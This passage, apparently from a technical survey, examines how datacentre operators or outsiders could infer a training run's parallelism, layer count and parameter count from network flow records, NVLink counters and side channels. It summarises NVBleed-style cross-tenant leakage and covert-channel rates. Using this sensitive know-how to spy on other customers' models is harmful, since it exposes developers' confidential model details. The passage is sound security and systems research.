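In the 512-GPU example, this step alone would produce eight separate clusters of 64 GPUs instead of one cluster for the whole run. Each cluster would contain eight stages in eight copies. The run would be split this way because each GPU exchanges gradients and activations on the outer network only with GPUs that hold the same tensor slice. GPUs that hold different slices communicate only over NVLink, which the flow records don't cover.

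LLMPrism's second step merges clusters that sit on the same servers. All eight clusters in the example occupy the same 64 servers, so they become one job with 512 GPUs. In a test on 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism found 19 jobs this way.

When the example run grows from 512 to 4,096 GPUs, the cluster becomes eight times as large, while one GPU's traffic total hardly changes. The method also tolerates some gaps in the records, because a ring missing one link still connects all its members and pipeline traffic often provides a second route between them.

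The count depends on where the operator collects the records. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a proposal for reducing congestion by moving jobs around a shared cluster, points out that a data-parallel group spread over several racks produces only one flow into and one flow out of each rack, however many of its GPUs the rack holds, because the rest of the ring stays inside the rack. An observer with records only from the switches above the racks would in effect count racks and miss most of the GPUs.

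Merging by server could also make two jobs look like one if they ran on the same set of servers. In Alibaba's cloud, about 83% of containers, the isolated software environments in which customers run their jobs, have eight network cards, which normally means they have all of a server's GPUs. Most of the others have fewer, so a server may host more than one customer. An observer would also have to exclude storage servers, since otherwise any two jobs that read from the same storage would end up in one cluster.

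### Telling pipeline pairs from data-parallel pairs

Once LLMPrism has found a job, it divides the job's flows into training steps using change-point detection, a family of statistical methods that find when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. In the example, the pause after the run of pipeline messages and the data-parallel burst marks the boundary between steps.

LLMPrism then compares the sizes of the flows between each pair of GPUs. If all the flows are the same size, it labels the pair as pipeline parallel, and otherwise as data parallel. Pipeline messages normally have one size, such as the 16.8 MB in the example. Gradient traffic often varies more because training software commonly sends the gradients in several portions, which may differ in size.

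This rule fits common software, but a developer's settings can break it. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) describes training traffic as containing many large flows of the same size and, in that context, mentions data-parallel flows of a gigabyte or more. For example, if the eight GPUs in a data-parallel group use the ring method to combine their 2.19 GB of gradients in one piece, each sends 14 equal segments of 274 MB, and the rule would mislabel the pairs as pipeline pairs. Conversely, if microbatches contain different numbers of tokens, pipeline messages vary in size and look like gradient traffic. Timing would help in both cases, because gradient segments are sent in quick succession once per step, while pipeline messages are spread over most of the step.

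LLMPrism corrects some errors by transitivity. If GPUs A and B belong to the same data-parallel group, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. Suppose four GPUs form a ring and LLMPrism labels A–B, B–C and C–D as data parallel but D–A as pipeline parallel. The first three labels already put A and D in the same group, so the fourth must be wrong. Transitivity works less well for the opposite error, because a single pipeline pair mislabeled as data parallel would connect the groups of two different stages and spread the mistake to their other members.

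The Huawei team tested the labels on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. With one minute of flow records, LLMPrism classified 96% of the pairs correctly, and 100% after the correction. Its reconstructed training timelines were off by at most 0.3%, which would be about 20 milliseconds for a seven-second step.

The corrected labels are enough to calculate the size of every group. In the 512-GPU example, the data-parallel pairs form 64 groups of eight, so DP is 8. Pipeline pairs link these groups into chains of eight, so PP is 8. That leaves 512/(8 × 8) = 8, which must be TP if the developer divides the work in no other way. An observer could then apply the volume formulas to the message sizes, which flow records also contain.

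### Working from one reading per second

Alibaba's engineers had less data because they could not record individual connections. Liu and colleagues write that this would have meant changing network software inside customers' containers, which they ruled out for privacy, security and stability reasons. They had the throughput of each network card, averaged over one second. They also knew how many GPUs each customer had ordered and which server each card was in, so SkeletonHunter did not have to estimate the size of the run.

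The readings show regular bursts. In a 900-second recording of one container's cards, throughput repeatedly rises to as much as 15 gigabits per second, with little or no traffic between the peaks. The real peaks are much higher, close to the cards' full speed, but each reading is an average over one second and so understates them. Liu and colleagues attribute the bursts to the exchange of gradients at the end of each training step.

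*MonkeyTree* supports this interpretation. For the Llama and GPT models it examines, data-parallel traffic on the data-centre network is 7.5 and 29.4 times as large as pipeline traffic, respectively. The difference is smaller in the 512-GPU example, where a GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends 3.83 GB of gradients and, across both directions, 1.07 GB of pipeline messages. The gradients still stand out in one-second readings because they leave the card in a fraction of a second. The card would show about 1 gigabit per second for most of the step, then a single reading of about 30, or two smaller peaks if the burst spanned two readings.

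SkeletonHunter compares the rhythm of these readings across cards. It uses a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a series into windows and calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each window. A burst every seven seconds or so appears as a peak near 0.14 cycles per second, with weaker peaks at multiples of that frequency. Readings taken once per second can't show any rhythm faster than one cycle every two seconds, so they average together individual pipeline messages, which are about 190 milliseconds apart in the example. Liu and colleagues also tried wavelets and an ordinary Fourier transform, but chose the short-time version because it needed the least computation of the methods that can track changes over time.

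The system then uses hierarchical clustering, which arranges items in a tree by similarity, to group cards with similar frequency patterns. GPUs at the same position in different copies of the model do the same work on different text, so their cards should show the same frequency pattern. Each group should therefore contain one card from every copy, and its size should equal DP.

Similarity alone could produce groups of any size, so Liu and colleagues add three constraints:

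- The groups should be as equal in size as possible. Formally, the algorithm minimises the variance of the group sizes, (1/k) × Σ(|cᵢ| − c̄)², where k is the number of groups, |cᵢ| is the size of group i and c̄ is the average size.
- The total number of cards, N, must be divisible by the average size, rounded to a whole number.
- No group may contain two cards from the same server, because the GPUs in one server are assumed to work on the same copy of the model.

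The rounded average is the estimate of DP, and N/DP gives the product TP × PP. To separate the two factors, SkeletonHunter uses the timing of each group's bursts. Successive pipeline stages do the same work at slightly different times, so the time shifts show the order of the stages and how many there are. The number of stages is PP, and dividing the product by PP gives TP.

### The 512-GPU example again

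Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with 512 GPUs and TP, PP and DP all equal to 8, the same group sizes as in the example here. If the clustering works, it produces 64 groups of eight GPUs, so DP is 8 and TP × PP is 512/8 = 64. Seven combinations give that product, from 1 × 64 to 64 × 1. Eight distinct time shifts would identify eight pipeline stages, so PP would be 8 and TP would be 64/8 = 8.

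The result also shows which cards need to communicate. SkeletonHunter checks connections by sending small test messages, or probes, between cards. Its starting list leaves out pairs on different rails, which reduces the possible destinations for each card from 512 to 64. In the example, a card communicates with only nine of those 64: the seven other members of its data-parallel group and its two neighbours in the pipeline.

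The constraints still allow seven group sizes. There are 64 servers, and a group can take at most one card from each, so no group can have more than 64 cards. Groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards would all split the 512 cards equally with no more than one card per server, so the traffic is needed to choose between them.

This works only if the traffic differs between pipeline stages. All eight GPUs in a server send the same amounts at the same times because they hold equal slices of the same layers, so frequency patterns can't separate them. Instead, the rule about servers splits each stage's 64 cards into eight groups of eight. The six middle stages also send almost identical amounts. If the clustering failed to separate pairs of stages, it could form 32 groups of 16 and report a DP of 16 with a TP × PP of 32. The product would still be 512, so the result would not look wrong.

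Timing could separate the stages, but the differences are small compared with the interval between readings. In the example, one stage takes about 0.12 seconds for the backward pass of a microbatch, so the last bursts of neighbouring stages would be about 0.12 seconds apart, and those of the first and last stages less than a second apart. An observer would have to infer the shift from how each burst divides between two readings, average this over many steps, and keep the clocks of all the servers synchronised. Alibaba's jobs are easier because their training steps are longer, typically about 30 seconds according to Liu and colleagues. With the same number of microbatches, the shift between neighbouring stages would be about half a second.

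The first stage bursts before the second when the bursts carry activations, which travel forward through the pipeline. Liu and colleagues write that this order always holds, but the backward pass reaches the first stage last, so gradient bursts would come in the opposite order unless the software makes all the stages wait and start together. In that case, the gradient bursts would have no shift. An observer can count the stages in either direction but needs to know which kind of burst the readings contain.

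SkeletonHunter's server constraint fails for some ordinary configurations. If a developer trains with sharded data parallelism alone, all 512 GPUs belong to one data-parallel group, including the eight in each server. The constraint excludes this configuration, so the largest data-parallel group SkeletonHunter could report has 64 GPUs. The earlier 32-GPU run that Li and colleagues worked through would also break the constraint, because its data-parallel groups are inside the machines. Its gradients never reach the network cards, so the bursts that SkeletonHunter relies on would be missing.

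### What SkeletonHunter's evaluation measured

Alibaba's deployment of the system covers more than 40,000 network cards and about 2,000 jobs at a time. In an evaluation of more than two million jobs over six months in 2024, the system found 4,816 network failures. Of its alarms, 98.2% were correct, and it caught 99.3% of the failures known to Liu and colleagues. It identified the faulty component with 95.7% accuracy.

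None of these figures measures how often the inferred groups were right. Liu and colleagues don't compare the inferred DP, TP or PP with the configurations customers used, and they say they have little information about those configurations. The 98.2% and 99.3% are results for failure detection, not for the whole system, and they don't apply to its first step.

Successful failure detection is only weak evidence that the groups are correct. Many of the faults in the paper affect a whole component, such as a network card that stops responding or a switch that goes offline. Almost any probe that crosses the component would reveal such a fault, even if the probe connected two GPUs that never exchange training data. In addition, the count of missed failures comes from customers' complaints, so it leaves out failures that nobody reported.

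The reduction in probes is somewhat more informative. With 512 cards, probing all pairs takes about 560 seconds. Removing pairs on different rails shortens this to 65 seconds, and using the inferred groups shortens it further to 8 seconds. The last reduction is 87%, close to the 86% that the example configuration would allow. SkeletonHunter therefore seems to keep roughly the expected number of pairs, though some of them could still be the wrong ones.

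Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inference can fail. Some customers rent a cluster to debug a model or a communication library, which produces none of the usual patterns, and new ways of dividing the work may cause clustering errors. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the inferred groups still match the observed bursts before sending probes. This would catch some errors, but not cases where two stages with the same rhythm are mistaken for each other, because both would still match.

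### How regular the traffic is

Both methods need traffic that repeats from one step to the next. Network engineers have designed several other systems around this repetition. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), for instance, uses the configuration to predict a job's traffic, including which transfers must wait for others, and plans the optical connections between parts of a data centre before the job starts. Inferring the configuration from the traffic is harder, because different configurations can produce nearly the same readings.

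*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* suggests how much of the traffic is repetition, at least in simulation. It looks for periods when all the flows in part of the network keep a steady rate, and estimates that skipping them would make a simulation run 120 times as fast for a GPT model and 60 times as fast for a mixture-of-experts model. For the GPT model, the average error in the time that flows take to complete would be 1%.

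In *FlowPulse*, Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to byte counts at switch ports. They study networks that use packet spraying, in which a switch spreads the packets of each flow over all available paths. They argue that the volume at each port should still be nearly the same in every training step, because each step repeats the same all-reduce and spraying divides it almost evenly. They call this property temporal symmetry. FlowPulse raises an alarm when a port deviates from its expected volume by more than 1%.

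If one server sends d bytes to another through a network with s spine switches, of which f are unusable for this pair, each remaining spine switch should carry d/(s − f) bytes. With 16 spine switches, the 3.83 GB of gradients from one GPU in the 512-GPU example would put 239 MB on each. If one path failed, the others would each carry 255 MB, almost 7% more, and an observer who didn't know about the failure could mistake the increase for a change in the job. Each spine-switch port carries only a small part of the exchange, but the port that faces the server carries the full 3.83 GB even when a path fails.

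In simulations with 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches, Krebs and colleagues detected a link that lost 1.5% of its packets without false alarms. Detection was harder when losses were smaller, the network had more paths, or the all-reduces were smaller. The 1% threshold suggests that port counts could be very sensitive to changes in a job. For instance, raising DP from 8 to 64 in the example would increase a GPU's gradient traffic by 12.5%.

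Krebs and colleagues simulated a single ring all-reduce with the same volume each time, so their experiment tested whether spraying preserves a regularity they had built into the workload. It doesn't show that real training traffic repeats to within 1%. Their design also changes the communication library to mark the packets of one all-reduce and gives those packets priority over other traffic, whereas an ordinary port counter would add all the traffic together. Krebs and colleagues leave all-to-all exchanges, whose volumes change from step to step, to future work.

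### How far the two results carry

The LLMPrism test is the better evidence of the two because it compares inferred labels with known ones. The Huawei team could do this only for internal jobs, since it doesn't know its customers' configurations. Five jobs is a small sample, even if each contains many pairs. The software treats all the pairs in a job alike, so if the size rule works for one data-parallel pair, it will probably work for most of the others. The result is therefore closer to five successes than to thousands, and all five jobs came from one company and were the same size.

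The two systems differ in which quantities they infer and which they already have:

| Quantity | LLMPrism, from flow records | SkeletonHunter, from card throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the run | Number of GPUs in the merged cluster | Known from the customer's order |
| DP | Number of GPUs joined by data-parallel pairs | Number of cards in a group with the same rhythm |
| PP | Length of the chains that pipeline pairs form | Number of distinct time shifts |
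| TP | Remaining factor, N/(DP × PP) | Remaining factor, N/(DP × PP) |

The operator does not observe tensor parallelism directly in either case. The quotient in the last row equals TP only if the developer uses no parallelism other than data, pipeline and tensor. With context parallelism, the quotient would be TP × CP, so 16 could mean a tensor group of 16, or a tensor group of eight with the text split into two chunks. An error in DP or PP would also make the TP estimate wrong. If a tensor group extended over two servers, its traffic would appear in the flow records, but LLMPrism has no label for tensor parallelism. It would probably label these pairs pipeline parallel, because tensor exchanges also have a constant size.

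Both operators also know their own wiring. LLMPrism needs a record of which network cards share a server, and SkeletonHunter needs both this and the number of GPUs in the job. Without a map of the servers, an outsider with the flow records of the 512-GPU run would find eight clusters of 64 and couldn't immediately tell whether they belonged to one run or eight. Timing would help, since eight clusters that start every step at the same moment are unlikely to be independent. An outsider who had only throughput could try to count the cards whose throughput follows the same rhythm. Liu and colleagues don't test this, and it could fail if separate jobs with similar configurations had nearly the same step length.

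Recovering expert parallelism from traffic is almost untested. Liu and colleagues include a traffic map of a mixture-of-experts model on 512 GPUs, which is still sparse but has a different pattern from the dense model's. They state that their method can also classify expert parallelism, but they report no experiment. Neither of LLMPrism's two labels covers it. The amounts sent in an all-to-all usually vary, so the size rule would tend to label expert pairs as data-parallel. This might not change the estimate of DP in the many frameworks that form expert groups inside the data-parallel groups, but it could merge unrelated groups under newer methods that group the GPUs separately for expert layers.

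No independent group seems to have repeated either result as of October 2026. The public data samples from SkeletonHunter contain probe results such as delay and packet loss, but not the throughput readings and configurations needed for a replication. A dataset from Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, is more promising. It contains training logs and network traffic from a cluster of 2,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs on 200-gigabit Ethernet. If the logs include the group sizes, researchers outside the cloud companies could infer configurations from the traffic and check them against the logs.

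Researchers could also generate their own test traffic. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) presents DLNetBench, a program that directly runs the collective operations of a chosen parallelisation strategy. It covers plain and sharded data parallelism, and combinations with pipeline and tensor parallelism. It can also run several jobs at once so that they compete for the network. Researchers would know the true configuration of every job and could vary it systematically, including cases where the size rule or the server constraint should fail. Benchmark traffic would still be more regular than traffic from customers who debug, restart and change their jobs.

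## What does NVLink traffic add to what the outer network shows?

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter can only infer the size of the tensor group, because tensor exchanges normally stay on NVLink in a cluster of eight-GPU servers. An observer with NVLink records could measure that size and also find the number of layers, which the outer network doesn't show directly.

### From tensor exchanges to the shape of the model

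In the 512-GPU example, good flow records from the outer network already give DP = 8, PP = 8 and a remaining factor of 8. If the gradients are 16-bit, the records also give a parameter count of 70 billion. If the remaining factor is TP, the pipeline messages give b·s·h = 2²⁶.

The number of layers is still unknown. At about 12h² parameters per layer, a model with 70 billion parameters could have roughly 350 layers of width 4,096, 87 of width 8,192 or 22 of width 16,384, and all three widths fit the product. Someone who knows current designs would pick the middle one, but they would be guessing that the developer followed common practice.

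Observing individual NVLink transfers would settle the question. As in the earlier reverse calculation, 40 tensor exchanges per microbatch imply 80 layers, which leaves 8,192 as the only suitable width. The ratio of tensor to pipeline transfers gives TP, which helps when the developer also splits long texts between accelerators (CP). TP 4 with CP 2 produces the same factor of 8 on the outer network as TP 8 alone, but the ratio would be 6 instead of 14.

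An observer who also has records from the outer network may need only a running total of NVLink traffic to count the layers. In the example, each GPU sends 300 GB over NVLink per step. The outer network records show 32 microbatches per step and, with TP = 8, imply a tensor exchange of 235 MB. Dividing 300 GB by 32 × 235 MB gives 40 exchanges per microbatch, the same number as before. The observer can calculate the 300 GB by multiplying the average NVLink rate over several minutes by the length of a step, which the gradient bursts on the outer network reveal. This doesn't require an instrument that can separate the exchanges, which occur more than 170 times per second.

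This calculation needs an accurate total. If the counter also included 10% overhead, the result would be 44 exchanges, which fits 11 layers per stage and a model with 88 layers. With 5% overhead, it would be 42, which fits seven layers per stage with recomputation. If the NVLink switches do part of the addition, each GPU sends little more than one buffer per exchange instead of 1.75, and the total falls by more than a third. An operator may be able to check whether they do, since NVIDIA's *NVLink Info* lists reduction settings among the fields that its network-management software can collect.

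NVLink records alone are much less informative. They don't show the size of the run, and their totals don't determine TP, because all eight GPUs in a server would have equal totals whether they formed one tensor group of eight or two groups of four.

### What the counters record

NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists the measurements, called fields, in DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), the company's monitoring software for data centres. There are separate fields for the bytes a GPU sends and receives over NVLink, both in total and for each link. The older per-link fields cover 18 links. A newer version takes the link number as an input, so it also works for Rubin, a GPU generation with 36 links. GPUs with NVLink 5, the version in GB200 racks, also have running totals of packets, and the switches have throughput counts for each port. Not every GPU and driver supports every field.

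None of these fields breaks traffic down by destination. In older servers such as NVIDIA's DGX-1, NVLink connects pairs of GPUs directly, so the count for one link still gives the traffic between two particular GPUs. In current large servers and racks, every link leads to a switch, so a per-link count covers only part of one GPU's traffic and doesn't show where that part goes.

Overhead is a practical problem for the layer calculation because DCGM's profiling counts include packet headers. The catalogue lists a second count without headers for the link between the CPU and GPU in combined chips, but not for NVLink. On NVLink 5, an observer who knew the header size could estimate the overhead from the packet totals. On older versions, the observer would have to measure the overhead with a transfer of known size.

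The port counters on the outer network, listed in NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields*, don't record destinations either, but the operator can often get flow records for that network as well.

### What one user can learn about another

A link counter adds up the traffic of everyone who uses the link, so a user who can read it may learn what others are doing. *NVBleed* (2025) tested this on a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and on a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. The researchers read NVLink counters while another program ran and could identify which of 18 applications it was. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that were right with the share of each application's runs that the method found, was 97.8%. Random guessing among 18 equally common applications would be right about 6% of the time.

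The main experiments ran inside a single virtual machine, but some of the leakage also crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud. This is more serious because cloud providers rely on virtual machines to keep customers apart.

Timing leaks information too, in addition to counters. When two programs use the same link, each slows the other down, and a program can detect this by timing its own transfers. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) measured this slowdown between two V100s without any special privileges. A small transfer took about 28,000 clock cycles on a quiet link and 68,000 on a busy one. Four molecular-dynamics programs produced visibly different timing traces, but the team had not yet trained a classifier to tell them apart. This was weak evidence on its own that outsiders could identify applications, and *NVBleed* later provided much stronger evidence.

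Both studies also measured how quickly one program could signal to another by keeping the link busy. Zhang and colleagues reached 45,500 bits per second with 3.2% errors, and *NVBleed* reached about 70,600 with 4.8%. At the lower rate, each bit takes 22 microseconds, while a tensor exchange in the 512-GPU example lasts a little over a millisecond, so timing this fine might be enough to pick out single tensor exchanges. However, the sender and receiver in these tests cooperated, and neither study tried to pick out the exchanges of a training run.

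Recognising an application is also much easier than recovering a configuration. A classifier trained on traces of all 18 applications only has to choose the closest match, and nobody needs to know why the traces differ. *NVBleed* did not attempt to find TP or the number of layers, which would require an observer to infer numbers from the traffic, including for models the observer has never seen.

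Another limitation is that the results may not carry over to other hardware. P100 and V100 GPUs use the first two generations of NVLink, and their direct connections make it easy for two users to share a link. On a machine with switches, each GPU has its own links to the switches, so users with separate GPUs would interfere with each other mainly inside the switches or at a GPU that both were accessing.

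More recent studies have found leaks on other shared hardware. *PAGE404* (2026) examines the GH200, which connects a CPU to a Hopper GPU through a version of NVLink. A program in one partition of the GPU could distinguish workloads in another, including language models, with around 90% accuracy or more. It could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The leak came from moving memory pages between the CPU and the GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) found a leak through the server's main memory between two GPUs that had no NVLink connection. Better separation on NVLink would therefore not stop all leaks between programs that share a server, but neither study measured the exchanges between GPUs during training.

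Leaks between users are probably a minor concern for a large training run, because it normally occupies whole servers and no other customer uses the same NVLink connections. The *NVBleed* result matters more as evidence of how much information byte totals contain, whoever reads them. In a large run, that is most likely an administrator.

### Who may read the counters

NVIDIA restricted access to GPU performance counters years before *NVBleed*, after a 2018 paper showed that the counters could leak information between programs. NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes the flaw as a side channel that may expose data from applications on the GPU. An attacker needs local access to the machine to exploit it. According to NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the restriction affects Linux drivers from version 418.43 and Windows drivers from 419.17. When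 the restriction is active, ordinary users need an administrator's permission to read the counters.

How well this works depends on the operator. In 2019, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Patches Eight Security Vulnerabilities Across Most Product Lines* reported that users had to take further steps after installing the new drivers to fix the problem. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a March 2026 help page from the cloud provider Crusoe, says the restriction has since become the default. It also explains how to lift the restriction, because developers need the counters to find out why their programs are slow.

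NVIDIA's R610 drivers give administrators finer control over profiling. An administrator can now let a user profile only that user's own work, profile everything on the device, or record hardware traces, so developers can tune their programs without access to device-wide counts. NVIDIA does not present the change as a response to *NVBleed*.

NVIDIA's help page doesn't list which performance counters are restricted, so it is unclear whether these restrictions cover all the NVLink figures, including DCGM's plain throughput fields. *NVBleed* used NVLink counters about six years after the restriction began. Either the restriction did not cover those counters, it was not active on the test machines, or the program that read the counters had administrator rights.

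A customer who rents a virtual machine in the cloud is usually its administrator, so restricting the counters to administrators doesn't stop that customer from reading them. Instead, the provider's virtualisation software has to keep other customers' traffic out of the readings. NVIDIA also offers confidential computing, a mode designed to protect a customer's data even from the machine's operator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes performance counters in its discussion of the threats to this mode.

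Administrators can collect the readings centrally with tools such as NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, whose software agent regularly gathers DCGM measurements from enrolled machines, as NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* explains. The hard part for an outsider is getting the administrator's permission, or some assurance that the administrator has passed on the true figures.

### When a rack replaces the server

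In a GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs on NVLink instead of eight, developers can keep more than tensor traffic off the outer network.

Suppose the developer moves the 512-GPU run to eight such racks and uses 64 GPUs in each. The developer could put a complete copy of the model in every rack, so that only gradients pass between racks. Or each rack could hold one pipeline stage for all eight copies, so that only pipeline messages pass between racks. The table compares what an observer could infer from flow records on the outer network, for a GPU in the middle of the pipeline.

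| Placement | Sent per GPU and step on the outer network | What the observer can still infer | What the observer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers | 4.9 GB | DP, PP and, by division, TP; parameter count; microbatches; b·s·h | – |
| One copy per rack | 3.8 GB | DP; parameter count | PP, TP, microbatches, b·s·h |
| One stage per rack | 1.1 GB | PP; microbatches | DP, TP, parameter count, b·s·h |

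If each rack holds one copy of the model, an observer of the outer network can still work out the parameter count, because it doesn't depend on how the developer divides the copy. 64 GPUs with 1.09 billion gradients each give 70 billion parameters, whether TP × PP is 8 × 8 or 4 × 16. If each rack holds one stage, gradients never reach the outer network, so the observer can't use them to estimate the model's size, for which they are the best clue, and SkeletonHunter can't detect the bursts it relies on.

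Counting a job's GPUs also becomes harder. LLMPrism merges clusters that occupy the same servers, but a GB200 rack consists of separate servers, called compute trays, with four GPUs each. In both rack placements, if corresponding GPUs sit in the same position in every rack, a GPU exchanges outer-network data only with GPUs in the matching trays of other racks. Merging by server would therefore find 16 jobs of 32 GPUs instead of one job of 512. The operator can avoid this mistake by treating each rack as one machine, and could use DCGM's fields for a GPU's chassis, tray and NVLink group to identify which GPUs belong together. An outsider with only flow records wouldn't have those fields.

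Mixture-of-experts models lose even more of their outer-network traffic. An expert group of 64 GPUs covers eight ordinary servers, so if tokens spread evenly, each GPU sends seven eighths of them to other servers over the outer network. In a 72-GPU rack, the whole exchange can stay on NVLink. The 256-GPU example in NVIDIA's report on Megatron Core, described earlier, has four pipeline stages of 64 GPUs, and each stage contains complete tensor, context, data and expert groups. If each stage had its own rack, the outer network would carry almost nothing but pipeline messages, which don't reveal whether the model has experts.

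A run that fits into a single rack sends none of its collective operations over the outer network, so an observer there would learn as little as one at a data-centre uplink. Larger racks can hide larger runs in this way, and Google's much larger TPU pods already have the same effect.

The operator may still have the NVLink counters, but these give only totals, whereas the outer network could give flow records. With one copy per rack, pipeline messages add 1.07 GB to the 300 GB of tensor traffic that each GPU sends per step. This is less than 0.4%, so a small error in the estimate of packet headers would hide it. With one stage per rack, gradients add 3.83 GB, or 1.3%. Each GPU sends them in a burst at the end of the step, which would make them easier to find, but the burst lasts only about 20 milliseconds at the NVLink speed assumed earlier. A counter read once a second would average it with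 the surrounding tensor traffic.

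## What does all-to-all traffic reveal about a mixture-of-experts model?

When a layer's experts are spread across several servers, the network between them carries the all-to-all exchanges that send tokens to the experts and back. This traffic depends on the text as well as the configuration, because the router picks experts for each token. An observer could therefore learn something about the routing, and perhaps about the text.

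### Dispatch and combine in one layer

At the start of an MoE layer, each accelerator holds h activation values for each of its T tokens. The dispatch sends a copy of a token's values to each of its k experts. After the combine, the token's own accelerator adds up the experts' results using weights from the router.

The backward pass uses the same routes. The token's accelerator sends the gradient of the layer's output to the chosen experts, and they return the gradient of their input. Each MoE layer therefore needs four all-to-alls per microbatch, two in each pass. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* counts 116 in one forward pass of DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 MoE layers, and the backward pass adds another 116. Each GPU takes part only in the all-to-alls for its own pipeline stage.

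If the router spreads tokens evenly over a group of E accelerators, each one keeps 1/E of its copies and sends the rest. With w bytes per value, a dispatch then amounts to

T × k × h × w × (E − 1)/E bytes

per accelerator. The combine follows the same formula, possibly with a different w. The last factor is close to 1 in any large group, so the volume reveals little about E. The formula assumes that the software sends a separate copy for every chosen expert.

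### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives almost everything the formula needs. The model has h = 7,168 and k = 8, and its expert groups have 64 GPUs in eight servers. The GPUs dispatch 8-bit values and combine 16-bit values, in both the forward and the backward pass. The report doesn't give the microbatch size, but sequences had at most about 4,000 tokens in pre-training, the main phase of training. Two short later phases used longer sequences. With one sequence of 4,096 tokens per microbatch, each GPU would send

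4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 1 × 63/64 = 231 MB

per dispatch. DeepSeek's software sends less than this between servers, because the router may choose experts in at most four servers and each of those gets only one copy of the token. The copy goes over InfiniBand to the GPU with the same number as the sender, which forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. This caps the cross-server part of a dispatch at 4,096 × 4 × 7,168 bytes, or 117 MB. On the way back, the GPUs in a server add up their results for a token before sending them, so the same limit applies to the combine.

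| Exchange in one layer | Bytes per value | With one copy per expert | Cap between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dispatch | 1 | 231 MB | 117 MB |
| Forward combine | 2 | 462 MB | 235 MB |
| Backward, gradients to the experts | 1 | 231 MB | 117 MB |
| Backward, gradients from the experts | 2 | 462 MB | 235 MB |
| Total per GPU and microbatch | | 1.39 GB | 0.70 GB |

The technical report doesn't state these volumes, but other publications support the calculation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) uses nearly the same formula for inference, multiplying three bytes (one for the dispatch and two for the combine) by 32 tokens, nine experts and about 7,000 values. The ninth expert is a shared one that every token uses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the successor model, likewise gives 3h bytes for each token-expert pair. The Megatron Core report gives 200 MB for a single dispatch at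 this scale, which lies between the two dispatch figures in the table.

Real volumes would differ a little. The 8-bit values come with one scaling factor per 128 values, which would add about 3% if each factor takes four bytes. The cap slightly overestimates traffic between servers, since a token's own server can be one of its four. If all eight servers are equally likely, a token goes to 3.5 other servers on average, and a dispatch sends 103 MB between servers.

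DeepSeek-V3 caps the number of servers each token can go to, but not all MoE models do, and DeepSeek-V4 dropped the cap. Without the cap, and with even routing, each DeepSeek-V3 token would go to about 4.6 other servers on average, and the dispatch would be about 136 MB.

### Whether the model has experts

An observer can most easily tell whether a model has experts at all. It is harder to work out the size of the expert groups, the value of k and how evenly the router spreads the load, and hardest to work out which experts each token used.

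Expert traffic is easy to notice because there is so much of it. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the training of Mixtral 8×7B, an open MoE model, on 128 GPUs in a production data centre. All-to-alls took up 33% to 55% of the time in each training iteration. They accounted for about 30% of all bytes sent for this model, which also used tensor parallelism, and more than 80% for two other MoE models trained without it.

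All-to-all traffic is also distinctive because its transfer sizes vary, whereas in dense training a given type of transfer normally has the same size in every microbatch. *FAST* (2025) profiled MoE training on 32 GPUs with one expert each, and found that some pairs of GPUs exchanged more than 12 times as much data as the median pair. The traffic pattern changed every few hundred milliseconds.

Uneven and changing all-to-all traffic is a better sign of experts than the presence of all-to-alls alone. Some software also uses all-to-alls to split long texts across accelerators, but those exchanges have portions of equal size. An observer could still miss an MoE model if its developer uses Megatron Core's simple dispatcher, which gathers all tokens on every GPU, or if each expert group fits inside one rack.

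### Group size, k and load balance

Experts exchange tokens only with accelerators that work on the same layer, so expert traffic stays within separate groups of GPUs in the traffic map that Liao and colleagues recorded. These groups appear as blocks in a traffic matrix, and an observer could work out the group size from the size of the blocks.

DeepSeek's forwarding makes one group of 64 GPUs look like eight groups of eight on the outer network, because each GPU exchanges tokens there only with the GPUs that have the same number in the other seven servers. Eight independent groups, each with one GPU per server, would produce the same map. NVLink records would help tell the two apart, because the independent groups would not need to forward tokens within a server.

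To find k, an observer could compare a dispatch with a pipeline message. Both carry the activations of the same T tokens, so T and h cancel:

dispatch / pipeline message = k × (w of dispatch / w of pipeline) × (E − 1)/E.

In DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't use tensor parallelism in training, a 16-bit pipeline message would be 4,096 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 58.7 MB. With one copy per expert, the dispatch is 231 MB, or 3.94 times as large. An observer who assumed that both used the same number format would conclude that k is 4. But the combine is twice as large as the dispatch, which suggests that the dispatch uses half as many bits per value. Doubling 3.94 and allowing for the factor of 63/64 gives k = 8.

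This method fails on the outer network if the software sends only one copy of a token to each server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* points out that InfiniBand traffic then depends only on the number of servers that a token goes to. An observer would measure a dispatch of about 103 MB and conclude that each token goes to an average of 3.5 other servers, which means four of the eight. From this, the observer could conclude only that k is at least 4.

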